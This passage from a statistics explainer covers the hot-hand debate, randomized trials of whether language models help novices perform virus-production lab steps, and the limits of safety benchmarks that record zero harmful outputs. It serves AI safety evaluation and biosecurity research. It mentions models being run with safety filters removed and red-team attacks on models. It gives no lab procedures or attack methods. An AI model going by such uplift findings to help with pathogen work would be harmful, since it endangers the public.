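All four estimates are positive, but the two experiments with the most shots per player have the smallest effects. That may be a coincidence, since the players and conditions also differed, but it is a reason not to treat 13 points as typical. The Olympic estimate comes almost entirely from the correction. Those players shot 2 points worse after hits, whereas steady shooters with 40 shots each would have shot 20 points worse. Avugos and colleagues declined to share their raw data, so Miller and Sanjurjo worked from published averages. A second set of shots from the same study gives an estimate of 11 points.

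The combined results are also less uniform than they appear in the table. According to Ritzwoller and Romano, the test of whether players beat their overall hit rate after three hits was significant for the Spanish players (p = 0.008) but not for the former college players (p = 0.34). Each of these experiments had one exceptionally streaky player.

In the latest version of this work, from 2024, Miller and Sanjurjo used several statistical methods to analyze data from four controlled shooting experiments, including data from players who returned for further sessions over six months. They report strong evidence of a hot hand across the experiments and within the same individuals over time. A single streaky session could have many causes, but a player who is streaky again months later is more likely to have a lasting tendency to get hot.

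### The three-point contest

The NBA's annual three-point contest is more like a game than these experiments are, but nobody defends the shots. A player takes five shots from each of five places around the three-point line and has 60 seconds to take all 25. In 2003 Koehler and Conley studied four years of the contest and found no evidence of a hot hand, even after announcers had spontaneously called a player hot.

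Miller and Sanjurjo watched recordings of 29 years of contests and analysed the 33 players who had taken at least 100 shots. They excluded the first two shots of each round, when players are still warming up and make only 26% and 39%, compared with 56% afterwards. The players' hit rate after three or more straight hits was 3.7 percentage points higher than on their other shots, or 6.3 points higher after correction for the bias. In their 2018 paper, they compared shots after three hits with shots after three misses, and the difference in the contests was 8 points.

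After correction, 28 of the 33 players shot better after a streak of hits. Eight had individually significant results on a measure that combined the frequency, length and success of their streaks, when one or two would be expected by chance. There was little sign of a cold hand. The estimates for individual players ranged from 34 points better after three hits (Hubert Davis) to 22 points worse (Peja Stojakovic). Much of this spread is noise, because the average was only 166 shots per player. Craig Hodges, who took the most shots, was 5 points better.

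The economists Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, used the same recordings to test whether the effect survives when a player moves. While he stayed in one place, making a shot raised his chance of making the next one by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on which of the five shots he was taking. A hit after two misses still helped, but two hits followed by a miss did not. On the first shot from a new place, a player who had made his previous shot was 2 percentage points less likely to score than one who had missed it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Making the last two or three shots before moving had essentially no effect.

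Lantis and Nesson also criticised how Miller and Sanjurjo had coded the data in a later version of the contest study. The first three shots of a round cannot follow a streak of three hits, but Miller and Sanjurjo had counted them as shots without a preceding streak. Since players shoot badly at the start, this made shots after a streak look better by comparison. When Miller and Sanjurjo left out those early shots, their estimate for the first shot in a new place fell from almost 9 points to about 5. The two teams still disagree about this shot, partly because Miller and Sanjurjo compare three straight hits with every other recent history, while Lantis and Nesson compare hits and misses with a run of misses.

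Lantis and Nesson conclude that a hot hand requires nearly identical shots and probably does not occur during live play. They cite experiments on motor learning in which people become more consistent as they repeat the same movement. Players take most game shots from a different place than their last one, so if moving ends the effect, the lack of a hot hand in game data may be real.

Their evidence that moving ends the effect comes only from the four shots in each round taken straight after a move. The contests they studied contain roughly 1,400 such shots, so the difference after one shot has a standard error of just under 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 3. This is good evidence against an effect as large as those within one location, but a small benefit is still possible.

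The evidence about longer streaks is much weaker. Of those 1,400 shots, perhaps 230 followed three hits and 130 followed three misses, so the standard error of the difference in hit rates is about 5 points. An observed difference near zero would be compatible with a true effect of up to 10 points, and Miller and Sanjurjo's estimate is only 5. The Cornell experiment also counts against the idea that any movement destroys the hot hand, because its players had to change position after every shot. But they moved along arcs at a constant distance from the basket, and the Cornell estimate is itself imprecise.

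### Free throws and games

Free throws provide a much larger set of nearly identical shots. According to Lantis and Nesson, a 2010 study by Arkes of every free throw in the 2005–06 NBA season found that making one raised the chance of making the next in the same set by about 3 percentage points. Lantis and Nesson's own analysis of 12 seasons found an increase of about 2 percentage points after one made shot and 4.5 after streaks of three or four.

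The old Celtics data pointed to a similar advantage of about 2 percentage points, but it was not significant. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky would have needed about 16,000 pairs of free throws, eight times as many as they had, for 80% power to detect an effect that small.

Shots from open play are harder to interpret, because success changes what both teams do next. After a player scores, he is more likely to take his team's next shot, and he takes it sooner and from farther away. The defenders guard him more closely, and their coach is more likely to call a time-out or assign a different defender to him. Researchers therefore try to adjust for the difficulty of each shot by comparing the result with how often a player of similar ability would usually score from that position under that pressure.

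The results of these studies conflict. Miller and Sanjurjo note that Rao (2009) and Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein (2014) found that even partial adjustments removed the drop in accuracy after several hits. The 2014 study had the most detailed adjustments at the time, and its average effect was slightly positive. But in *Hot Shots*, Lantis and Nesson (2021) compared field goals and free throws by the same players in the same games. They found that a player who had just made a field goal was no more or less likely to make his next one, and that longer streaks reduced his chance. This was still true after they adjusted for many features of the shots.

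None of these results shows that defenders' reactions completely hide a hot hand, or that there is no hot hand to hide. If the adjustment for shot difficulty misses some of the difficulty that defenders add, the estimate of the hot hand will be too low however many shots the researchers collect. A game study can therefore have high power and still fail to measure the player's underlying form. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that it may be impossible to either identify or rule out the hot hand in game data.

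Some critics consider a player's underlying form irrelevant. In a guest post on Gelman's blog, Molyneux (2017) argues that fans and athletes believe they see hot hands in real games, so experiments cannot prove them right. One example is a baseball manager who keeps a batter in the line-up because he has 10 hits in his last 20 attempts. If streaks do not help predict what happens next in a game, the manager is wrong even if a player shooting alone in a gym can get hot. Gilovich has also continued to defend the original conclusion. The game data are the best support for it because the bias barely affects them.

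This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the corrected Cornell result proves the fans right about games, but it doesn't justify the broader claim, made in 1985 and 1989, that earlier shots don't affect a player's shooting. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky ran the Cornell experiment because defence and shot selection made games hard to interpret, so they cannot easily dismiss it now that the corrected result is evidence against that claim.

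### What is now known about the hot hand

Ritzwoller and Romano complain that people confuse three questions: whether a hot hand exists, how large and common it is, and whether people exaggerate it. The hot hand does exist. Shooter 109's results are very hard to explain by chance, and the three-point contest and many thousands of free throws provide further evidence. Even Ritzwoller and Romano, who are more cautious than Miller and Sanjurjo, accept that shooting is not random for every player all the time.

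The size and frequency of the hot hand are much less certain. Under steady conditions, making one shot seems to raise the average player's chance of making the next by a few percentage points, and making three in a row probably raises it by more. The underlying changes in form could be considerably larger, because a few hits are weak evidence of a player's state. Nobody has a good estimate of what share of players get hot, or how often. In open play, the average effect after a hit appears to be close to zero once researchers adjust for shot difficulty, though their adjustments may be incomplete.

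The hot hand can be real even if people exaggerate it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of Stephen Curry, who might make 45% of his three-point shots in general and 50% after making two in a row, while people believe he makes 60% after two in a row. In 2015, Miller and Sanjurjo suggested calling this kind of exaggeration "hot hand bias". On this view, their correction refutes the claim that the hot hand does not exist, but leaves open whether people overestimate it.

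The fans in the 1985 survey probably did exaggerate the effect. When asked to imagine a player who makes 70% of his free throws, they guessed on average that he would make 74% of his second shots after making the first and 66% after missing it. That gap is 8 points, while the later NBA studies found a gap of 2 or 3.

The Cornell data suggest the same for field goals. Ritzwoller and Romano's p-value of 0.146 for streaks of one corresponds to a corrected gap of about 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. So although the correction restores evidence of a hot hand after three hits, the gap after one hit is still far below the 19 points that the fans had guessed.

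Ritzwoller and Romano are reluctant to draw this conclusion. They point out that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and that asking about a player who has "just made" a shot may suggest that the made shot matters. These problems could inflate the fans' guesses, but the effect would have to be large to explain a gap of 19 points.

There is much less evidence that players and coaches exaggerate. In the Spanish experiment, Miller and Sanjurjo asked players to rank their teammates by how much they improve after three straight hits. The players had not watched the sessions, but their rankings correlated at 0.6 with the actual improvements, so they evidently knew something about who gets hot. But a ranking does not show whether they expected an improvement of 5 points or 25, and neither do the bets of the Cornell players. Ritzwoller and Romano propose an experiment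 in which observers state the probability of a hit before every shot and earn more for accurate forecasts. Researchers could then compare the observers' beliefs directly with the shooting, if they collected enough shots to measure both.

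## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

Governments and AI companies worry that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much access to an AI system improves people's performance. By early 2025 the models were beating experts on written tests. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory.

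Righetti and the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported that 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The trial was designed to have 90% power but had much less, because far fewer people completed the tasks than the researchers had expected.

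### The design of the trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions. Both groups could search the internet, watch videos and read forums. One group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment, so the course could not cause a difference between the groups.

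The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. These represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless virus and did each task separately.

An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the investigators, the analysts and the people judging the work did not know who was in which group. Two coordinators collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups' samples together before assessment. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as failures in their original groups, which preserves the fair comparison that randomization creates. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

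Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the detailed analysis plan later, but before they learned who was in which group. That plan replaced the original z-test, which relies on a bell curve, with Fisher's exact test, which works better when very few people succeed. They also lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial ended. They were still blinded when they made both changes, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

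The test was one-sided at the 5% level, and the p-value was 0.76. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

### How the trial lost its power

To choose the sample size, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. At those rates, a z-test needs about 75 people per group for 90% power, and the trial had slightly more.

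The assumed rates came from estimates for each task. For the internet group, the estimate for cell culture was 53%, close to the 55% who succeeded. But the estimate for cloning was 58.5% and only 18% succeeded, and the estimate for virus production was 42% and only 12% succeeded. These errors compounded because a participant had to succeed at all three tasks.

Hong and colleagues used the internet group's completion rate to calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's.) Only the baseline rate comes from the data, so the calculation avoids the circularity of "observed power". The figures may be too high, because a direct calculation for Fisher's exact test, with 6.6% of the internet group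 succeeding, gives roughly 24% and 59%.

Whether the trial lost power depends on how the planned effect is measured. The planned rates imply a gain of 21.6 percentage points, a risk ratio (one completion rate divided by the other) of 2.15, and an odds ratio of 2.9. All three give the same completion rate for the AI group if 18.8% of the internet group succeed, as planned, but very different rates if only 6.6% do. The table shows the power in each case, using the original z-test.

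| Effect of AI | Internet group | AI group | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Same gain in percentage points | 6.6% | 28.2% | 97% |
| Same odds ratio | 6.6% | 17.1% | 65% |
| Same risk ratio | 6.6% | 14.1% | 45% |

The power to detect a 21.6-point gain rose, because yes-or-no outcomes vary less when rates are near zero. But the power to detect a doubling of the success rate fell by half, because doubling a small rate adds very few successes.

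### A doubling and a gain of 22 points

The trial's confidence intervals show the same contrast. The difference between the completion rates is 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 points, with a standard error of

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from about −9 to 6 points. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and obtained −9.9 to 6.9. The trial was designed to detect a gain of 21.6 points, about three times their upper limit.

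The risk ratio is 0.052/0.066 ≈ 0.79. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, and the standard error of this one's logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The logarithm of 0.79 is about −0.24, so its interval runs from −1.51 to 1.04, which converts back to a ratio between 0.22 and 2.8. The published interval, again from a more exact method, is 0.24 to 2.62. The planned ratio of 2.15 is well inside it.

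So the trial rules out the percentage-point gain assumed in its planning, but not the assumed doubling of the success rate. If 5% of novices succeed with the internet and 10% with AI, the rate doubles but rises by only 5 points, and the data are compatible with both the doubling and the 5-point gain.

Likelihood ratios indicate how strong the evidence is. With the best-fitting baseline rate for each hypothesis, the results are more than 100,000 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it adds 21.6 points, but only about 2.6 times as probable as if it doubles the completion rate. Someone who began at even odds between a doubling and no effect should still give the doubling a 28% chance.

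Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the decision. A policymaker can use the difference to estimate how many more people out of every hundred would succeed under the trial's conditions. But the trial gave participants only eight weeks, and real attackers could take longer. If their chance of success without AI were higher, doubling it would add many more successes than it did in the trial. The ratio might carry over better to other conditions, but nobody has shown that it does, and the trial measured it poorly.

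### Signs of a smaller benefit

Several other results favour the AI group. The table separates what the researchers planned from what they added later. The p-values are one-sided, except the one for time.

| Analysis | With AI | Internet only | Result | Planned in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.76 | Yes, main outcome |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 | Yes, secondary |
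| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 | Yes, supporting |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | p = 0.75 | Yes, secondary |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | p = 0.19 | Yes, secondary |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | p = 0.29 | Yes, secondary |
| Time to succeed at cell culture | 33 days | 39 days | p = 0.02 | Yes, exploratory |
| Steps within four tasks | Ahead on 21 | Ahead on 1 | No single test | Exploratory |
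| Success at a "typical" task | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | No |

The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from cell culture. The result for all participants just misses significance, but it does not support the absence of an effect. The observed gain of 13.6 points is about 4.6 times as probable if AI's true effect is 13.6 points as if it is zero. No other effect size would give a higher ratio, because 13.6 points fits the data best. The result among regular attenders is significant but less secure than it looks. Attendance came after random assignment, so selecting people by attendance can unbalance the groups, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust their significance threshold to account for testing several tasks.

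They had also registered a partial goal, or milestone, for each task. On the four tasks after the warm-up, the AI group was ahead on three milestones and almost level on the other, but none of the differences was significant.

The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps, but this is only moderate evidence that AI helped, because the steps are far from independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task must first have passed the other four, so a few early successes can put a group ahead all the way through. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of one group leading on at least 21 would be around one in 100,000, which would be much stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues instead modeled how far each person got through a task, and estimated a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

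The estimate of 1.42 comes from a Bayesian model that the researchers fitted after seeing the results. The model combines all five tasks, allows for differences in skill between people, and uses data from the other tasks to inform each task's estimate. The 95% interval around 1.42 runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI improves success at a typical task.

The ratio for completing a sequence of tasks can differ from the ratio for a single task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. The model's estimate for the actual core sequence is lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), likely in part because the AI group did slightly worse at cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives this interval as its best estimate in its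 summary and points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

Hong and colleagues also found that people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have helped a great deal. Their tests of whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others, such as those with more biology experience, have the same weakness.

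### What the forecasters expected

Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. This is right if "substantially" means by about 22 points, the increase the trial was planned to detect, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Active Site was more careful in its summary, claiming "some confidence there was not a large effect".

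Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues that the result was very informative because it surprised people. Before the result was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

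| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecaster expected. The superforecasters expected 8 points, which is slightly above the upper limit of 6.9. For a forecaster who was sure that 8% of novices would succeed with the internet, the results are strong evidence against AI doubling that to 16%, because they are about 50 times as probable if AI has no effect. But a forecaster willing to believe that the baseline is only 4% can still believe that AI doubles it. Forecasters therefore learned more from the trial about how hard the tasks are than about how much AI multiplies the chance of success.

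Righetti also considers the trial useful because it measured what novices could do alone, which experts had disagreed about. Future trials can use this baseline to choose a better sample size.

The forecasters changed their estimates of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, because the results rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

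The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have only about 25% power to detect even the 2030 effect. It would have about 97% power to detect a much larger effect, in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That result would lead the forecasters to roughly double their estimates of the risk.

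### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics say that novices are the wrong group to study, however precise the estimate. People with some training know what to ask an AI system and can recognise bad advice, so they would probably benefit first. By the time novices can complete the tasks, more skilled people may have been getting dangerous help for years. They also point out that some past attackers had scientific training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

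There are far more novices than experts, however, so even a small increase in what novices can do might matter if it applied to millions of people. The trial is relevant to that concern, but it cannot rule out danger from experts. Righetti agrees that researchers need to study experts too, but he expects those trials to be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

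Testing novices also reduced the trial's power. If 30% of a more experienced group succeeded without AI and 60% with it, a trial of the same size would detect the difference about 99% of the time. Experts differ widely in skill, which adds noise. Researchers could reduce that noise by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so that they mainly compare each expert with themselves. This would be harder with an eight-week course of laboratory work, because people learn skills during the first task that help them with the second.

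Anthropic's 2026 safety report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a text-based trial in which biologists with PhDs planned responses to virology problems. They averaged 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with the internet alone. This is consistent with the critics' view that trained people can already benefit, but it does not show how much they would improve in a laboratory.

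### Text-based trials

Most earlier studies of uplift had people write plans or answer questions. In one, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, 36 people worked in teams of three to plan an imaginary biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. The plans scored slightly worse with one model and slightly better with the other, and neither difference was significant. There were only 12 plans, four for each condition. A standard test comparing two groups of four has 80% power only if the true difference is more than two standard deviations, so the study could have missed a large benefit.

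OpenAI's trial of the same year was larger. Fifty biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and half of each group could use a version of GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant. When 25 people are compared with 25 others, a test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

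OpenAI had made its significance threshold stricter because it was comparing many outcomes, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this hid worrying differences. Such an adjustment limits false alarms but can greatly reduce power. If a test has 80% power at the 5% level, dividing the 5% equally between ten outcomes lowers the power for each to 50%. That is a serious loss in a safety study, where missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm. When several outcomes measure much the same ability, researchers can avoid much of the problem by combining them into one score chosen in advance.

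Both trials used models that are long out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest. A newer text-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a clear benefit. Researchers from Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI.

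Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.5 and a gain of 12 points. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts using only the internet.

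On one of the eight sets of tasks, the AI group scored slightly lower (53% against 58%), which Zhang and colleagues call statistically similar. They had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which may have removed most of the advantage of having AI. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. This result is therefore poor evidence that AI does not help with such work.

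### Why the trials disagree

The laboratory trial had enough power to detect an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. Their study did gain power from collecting many answers per person and from having ten people work under both conditions, so that they served as their own comparison. But an odds ratio of 4.16, as in their study, would have raised the laboratory trial's completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%, and Fisher's exact test would have detected that difference about 85% of the time. The corresponding risk ratio of about 3.4 is also outside the trial's confidence interval. The trial could have missed a smaller benefit because of low power, but it is not plausible that it missed one this large for that reason.

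Differences between the models do not explain the disagreement either. Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others. Active Site had removed the models' safety filters, which should if anything have made them more helpful. In the text-based study, 90% of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

The participants differed more between the two studies. Some in the text-based study had experience testing AI models or writing prompts for them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture can sometimes help a model identify what has gone wrong. But even skilled use of AI does not give someone the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

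The tasks are therefore the most likely explanation. In a written test, the AI's answer can be the final product, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, participants had to turn advice into physical work and repeat it until it succeeded. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong answers for the cloning task, where the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

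This explanation is still uncertain, because no study has given the same people both kinds of task. It also concerns models from mid-2025. Righetti notes that companies released four new frontier models during the laboratory trial and recommends running such trials about twice a year.

### What the 2026 guidelines say about power

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. It says researchers should consider a study's power and precision before taking a non-significant result to mean there is no effect. It also asks them to state in advance the smallest effect they could detect and the smallest that would matter in practice, and to consider an equivalence test if they want to show that an effect is small.

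The laboratory trial shows why researchers need to justify the smallest effect that would matter separately from the effect they expect. Its researchers based the sample size on the effect they expected and did not say whether a smaller one would also be dangerous. If they had registered 10 points as the smallest gain that would matter, they could have concluded that any gain was smaller than that. It is too late to choose that threshold now that the results are known.

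The guidelines also recommend a significance level of 0.5% or lower for new claims about the effects of AI, to prevent false positives in a young field. That level suits a company's claim that its product improves people's work. In a trial meant to detect a danger, it has the same drawback as OpenAI's adjustment unless the researchers recruit many more people. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would require about 250 people per group at the laboratory trial's one-sided 5% level. A two-sided test at the 0.5% level would require about 540 per group, seven times as many as the trial had.

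Researchers can also gain power by choosing a better outcome. The guidelines advise them to use pilot studies to check for floor effects, which occur when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails. Active Site ran pilots, but they made the tasks look much easier than they were. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or a longer trial. Researchers could also preregister progress through the steps as the main outcome. This would use information from people who fail to finish, though a novice who gets further may still be unable to make a virus.

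## Safety benchmarks that record no harmful output

A safety benchmark tests whether an AI model produces harmful output when given a fixed list of harmful requests, such as how to make a weapon. A person or another AI model scores each output, and the share of requests that get a harmful output is the model's harm rate. A model that is occasionally harmful can easily produce no harmful output on a short list, so a result of zero does not show that the model is safe.

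### The highest harm rate that fits a clean result

Suppose a model has the same small probability p of giving a harmful output on each prompt, independently of the others. The chance of n harmless outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the data do not reject at the 5% level is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

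p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of their examples. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the same reminder and complained that some were claiming complication rates of zero.

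AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful output on any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Over ten million requests like those in the benchmark, a rate just under that bound would produce about 57,000 harmful outputs. A model with a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000, and it has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench. To be 95% confident that ten million such requests would produce less than one harmful output on average, a developer would need about 30 million clean prompts. (Most real requests are harmless, so ten million ordinary uses should cause much less trouble.)

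The bound is the worst rate that fits the data, not the most likely one. Winkler and colleagues consider someone who expected the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one and was 95% sure it was less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, they should estimate the risk at about 0.02%, far below the 1.8% bound. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

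Treating the upper bound as an estimate is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the best estimate. Similarly, a developer who uses the upper bound as an old model's harm rate will exaggerate how much safer the new model is.

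### Detecting a difference between two models

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this takes far more data than bounding one model's harm rate. If the old model's harm rate is 1% and the new model's is 0.5%, 520 prompts will produce about five harmful outputs from the old model and two or three from the new one, a difference that chance can easily hide or reverse.

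Kaur simulated this comparison for eight test suites, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, with 2,100. AdvBench had a power of 22.6%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. For a common type of harm, with a rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

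These figures describe the size of each suite, not its quality. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight suites, although they measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur's test also treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of prompts. Developers usually give both models the same prompts, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing their scores prompt by prompt, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in prompt difficulty. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also fails, an exact paired test would need about 1,350 prompts for 80% power. If harmful outputs are rare accidents that could happen on any prompt, the two models will seldom fail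 on the same one, and pairing will hardly help.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Someone deciding between a higher harm rate p and a lower one q can use a likelihood ratio. For a clean result on n prompts it is

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^n

If the two possible rates of harmful output are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is (0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. A person who began at even odds should therefore still give the higher rate a 44% chance. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for the same 520 prompts is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls to about 7%. Kaur calculates that at those rates, 458 prompts with no harmful output are enough to change the odds tenfold.

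The tenfold change happens only if the model produces no harmful output in 458 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has about a 10% chance of doing that, and a model with a rate of 1% has about a 1% chance. Usually even the safer model would produce a few harmful outputs, and the evidence in its favour would be weaker. The tenfold change is therefore consistent with AdvBench's power of 22.6% at the same rates.

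A single harmful output can also be evidence that a model is relatively safe. The table gives the likelihood ratios for 520 prompts, calculated with Kaur's formulas.

| Rates compared | No harmful output | One harmful output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
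| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

If the true rate of harmful output is 1%, a test of about 500 outputs should produce about five harmful ones, so finding only one would be surprising. If the rate is 0.01%, the test will most likely produce none, and a single harmful output would nearly double the odds of the higher rate.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator who begins at even odds should require evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold before approving the release. The next table shows how many prompts different goals require. In the last two columns, the alternative is a harm rate half as large.

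| Harm rate | Clean prompts to exclude it with 95% confidence | Clean prompts for a hundredfold change in the odds | Prompts per model for 80% power to detect a halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 915 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 | about 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 | about 371,000 |

A suite of 2,100 prompts can meet the first two goals for a harm rate of 1%, but none of the goals for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. If the harm rate is below about one in 72,000, even finding no harmful output on that many prompts would not halve the odds. Nobody knows whether the most catastrophic kinds of misuse are that rare, but if they are, developers will need other evidence of safety.

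### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A better test can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus safe is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. This is the usual ratio for a non-significant result, with 90% as the power and 10% as the significance level. A benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide as much evidence as this one failed attack.

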